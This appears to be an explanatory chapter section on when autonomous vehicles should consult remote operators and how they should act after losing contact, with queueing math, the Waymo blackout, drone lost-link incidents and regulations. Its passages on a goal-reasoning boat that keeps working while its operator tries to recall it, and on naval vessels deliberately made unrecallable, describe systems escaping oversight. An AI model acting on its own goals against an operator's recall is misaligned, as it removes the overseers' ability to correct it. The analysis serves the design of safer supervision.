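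Suppose the survey boat is about to make its close passes beside the barge when it detects a flag that might mean divers are below. Its software puts the probability of divers at 30 per cent. The operator rates a close pass with divers in the water at a loss of 200, which allows for the chance that the boat would not hit them, and a wide detour that leaves an unnecessary gap in the chart at 10. Without an answer from the operator, the close pass has an expected loss of 0.3 × 200 = 60 and the detour one of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the boat would take the detour. A reliable answer would reduce the loss to zero, a saving of 7. If each minute of waiting adds a loss of 2, the boat should ask the operator if it expects an answer within three and a half minutes.

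If the operator gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, the expected loss after asking is 0.3 × 0.05 × 200 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 10 = 3.35. Asking then reduces the expected loss by only 3.65, and the longest worthwhile wait falls to about 1.8 minutes.

Now suppose the operator supervises several boats. Each sends a question every ten minutes on average, at random times, and the operator takes a minute on average to deal with one. A standard queueing model, in which the time per question also varies at random, gives these results:

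| Boats | Average wait for an answer | Cost to the boat that asks | Cost to all the boats of one more question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 minutes | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 2.5 minutes | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 5.0 minutes | 10.0 | 50.0 |

The last column is larger because every question also delays the boats behind it in the queue. A question worth 7 is worth asking with three boats but not with eight. With six, asking would help the boat, since 7 is more than 5, but hurt the fleet, since 7 is less than 12.5. Boats that consider only their own delay will therefore ask too many questions. With ten boats, questions arrive as fast as the operator can answer them, and the queue grows without limit.

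Designers can often make waiting less disruptive. The survey boat can run the fourth line and come back instead of floating beside the barge until the operator replies, so it loses almost no time. A car in a traffic lane has no such alternative, which is a reason for it to send its question before it has to stop.

### A blackout in San Francisco

The queueing model assumes that vehicles request help independently of each other. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affecting nearly a third of San Francisco led many Waymo cars to send the same query at once.

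Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the reply. During one outage, the cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

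Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. In over 96 per cent of these cases the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers moved. The number of stops overstates the effect of the questions, because it includes cars held up by ordinary traffic.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If all of them could answer three such questions a minute, a burst of 800 would take nearly four minutes to clear, and by then many of the cars would have reached another dark junction. Hiring more agents would help only up to a point. Waymo has since given staff a way to mark an area as having a blackout, so one person can give all the cars the context they need, which reduces the number of requests.

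### Five ways to act without a link

In a blackout, the vehicle's question reaches the operator but the answer arrives late. With a *lost link*, the operator and vehicle can no longer exchange commands and reports. The vehicle can detect only silence, so designers have to decide how long a silence counts as a lost link. If the limit is five seconds, the survey boat may return home because a passing ship blocked its radio. If the limit is five minutes, the boat travels more than 900 metres at six knots before it reacts.

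| Response to a lost link | Where it works | How it can defeat the operator's intent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Short interruptions in open water or clear air | The vehicle blocks a ferry lane, or runs out of fuel |
| Return to base | The way back is known to be clear | The vehicle abandons a nearly finished job, or leads an enemy to its operator |
| Land or stop | A quiet street or an empty field | The vehicle stops in a motorway lane, or lands on water |
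| Continue the mission | Underwater craft, which expect to be out of contact | The operator was trying to cancel the mission |
| Fall back on stated goals | The order includes a purpose and limits | The software misjudges the purpose, and nobody can correct it |

Suppose the survey boat loses its link at 13:25 with two lines still to run. The dock is 20 minutes away, and the tanker's pilot needs the chart by 14:00. If the boat holds its position, the pilot gets no chart. If it returns at once, it can deliver the chart over a cable at 13:45, but with two lines missing. If it continues its mission as written, it finishes the lines at 13:36 and then tries to send the chart by radio, which fails.

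A boat that falls back on its goals can do better. Under its order, delivering the chart on time matters more than completing it. The boat has time to finish both remaining lines, return to the dock by 13:56 and hand over a full chart. If three lines remained, finishing them all would make it late, at 14:02, so it should skip one. Corbett proposes that jammed drones fall back on stored key tasks, but this would achieve the same result only if one of those tasks was to deliver the chart by another route.

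But suppose someone has just found an old naval mine in the channel, and the operator is trying to call the boat back. The simple rule to return is now the best of the five, and the boat that reasons from its goals spends another eleven minutes over the mine. The boat has no onboard information that distinguishes this loss of contact from the one in the other case.

Robotaxi companies mostly have their cars stop somewhere safe when the link is lost. Motional's cars make a controlled stop, Waymo's drive on until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora's lorries leave the motorway if an agent fails to respond. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can reach a safe place without advice. That is doubtful if the car lost the link just after asking how to get past an obstruction.

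### Aircraft that flew on

A lost-link plan only helps if the vehicle carries it out. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, the same type of helicopter drone that had crashed in 2000, lost its link during a test flight from a Navy airfield in southern Maryland. It should have returned to the airfield by itself, but it flew about 37 kilometres north-north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators then regained control from another ground station and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the aircraft from following its lost-link procedure.

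Soldiers launched an Army Shadow drone from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January 2017 and lost contact with it. They searched southern Arizona, but nine days after the launch it turned up in a tree in the mountains near Denver, Colorado, roughly 1,000 kilometres away. News reports at the time did not establish why it had flown on. The usual figure for a Shadow's range, about 125 kilometres, is the reach of its radio link. Once contact is lost, how far it can fly depends on its fuel, which lasts for hours.

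The US Air Force used a more drastic remedy over Afghanistan in September 2009, when the pilot of a crewed fighter shot down a Reaper, a large armed drone. The Reaper's operators had lost control of it, and it was heading for the country's northern border. Operators can rarely count on having a fighter in the right place to do this.

These accidents also show why a lost-link procedure needs its own tests, since it may go unused for hundreds of flights, like the alternative endings in a Global Hawk's mission plan. Ideally, staff would cut the link during these tests without warning the team that wrote the software.

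### What aviation and maritime rules require

Aviation rules for lost links focus mainly on keeping the aircraft predictable. In the United States, operators of large unmanned aircraft that fly under special authorizations must plan a lost-link route in advance. An aircraft with a transponder can also transmit code 7400 to signal to air traffic controllers that it has lost its link, and controllers can then clear other traffic from the planned route. As the Fire Scout flight showed, the plan helps only if the aircraft follows it.

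The US rules for small drones, Part 107, require the pilot to check the control link before flight and to be able to direct the drone, but they do not prescribe what the drone should do if it loses the link. In the European Union, several classes of small drone must have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or to end the flight in a way that reduces the risk to people in the air and on the ground. A manufacturer can meet this requirement by making the drone return home or land. Neither set of rules requires the drone's response to depend on what its operator was trying to achieve.

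At sea, the international collision regulations make no exception for uncrewed vessels, which must keep a proper lookout and give way when required, even if they lose their link. A vessel counts as "not under command" if exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require, and at night it must show two red lights, one above the other. A boat that has lost its link but can still steer itself does not clearly fit that description. If it stops and drifts, other crews may not know whether to expect it to move.

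The IMO's 2026 code for autonomous cargo ships deals with such cases through fallback states, which designers prepare for conditions the ship cannot otherwise handle. The code does not apply to a small survey boat.

### How long an order stays valid

An operator in contact with a vehicle can cancel an order at any time. Without a link, the order stays in force until it expires, so someone has to decide beforehand when it should expire.

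The answer depends on how quickly events overtake the order and how much harm an outdated one could do. Suppose events make a given type of order wrong after an average of T hours, with the same risk in every hour. After t hours, the probability that the order is still right is e^(−t/T). If continuing gains G when the order is right and loses L when it is wrong, the vehicle should stop relying on the order after

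t = T × ln(1 + G/L)

If orders for a harbour survey go out of date after eight hours on average, and continuing wrongly does four times as much harm as continuing rightly does good, an order should expire after about 1 hour 47 minutes. If the harm is 100 times the gain, as it might be for an armed boat, the limit falls to less than five minutes. Operators can only guess at these values, and the risk is rarely constant, since a harbour changes faster at the start of a working day than at midnight. The formula still shows why one expiry time cannot suit every order.

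A few systems already block expired commands, and May Mobility says in its letter that its software does this. A recall command also needs an expiry, as well as the address of the intended vehicle. The need for an address became clear when an engine-stop command reached the wrong Shadow.

An order to stay put should normally last until someone with authority lifts it, while permission to proceed should lapse if conditions change. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that on 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at a junction when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to, then moved forward into a collision after cross-traffic briefly hid the officer. The car behaved as though the instruction had lapsed when the officer went out of view. Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the recall of all 4,488 cars covered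 this failure to stay stopped. If an officer leaves without lifting the order, a car can be stranded, and that is a good time for it to ask a remote agent.

For more than a century, weapons law has covered weapons that their users can no longer control. A Hague convention of 1907 bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which is less exact, requires a weapon to complete an attack within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator, so a drone without an antenna would have to break off.

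Some commanders might want a vessel that nobody can recall. Panter points out in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* that a government could send one to run a blockade, so that the other side must either fire first or let it through. The threat is credible because the government can no longer call the vessel back. But the other side may find it hard to tell such a vessel from one with a remote operator, and a government could also falsely claim that a vessel is beyond recall. If the other side doubts a true claim and waits for the vessel to turn round, the vessel will keep going.
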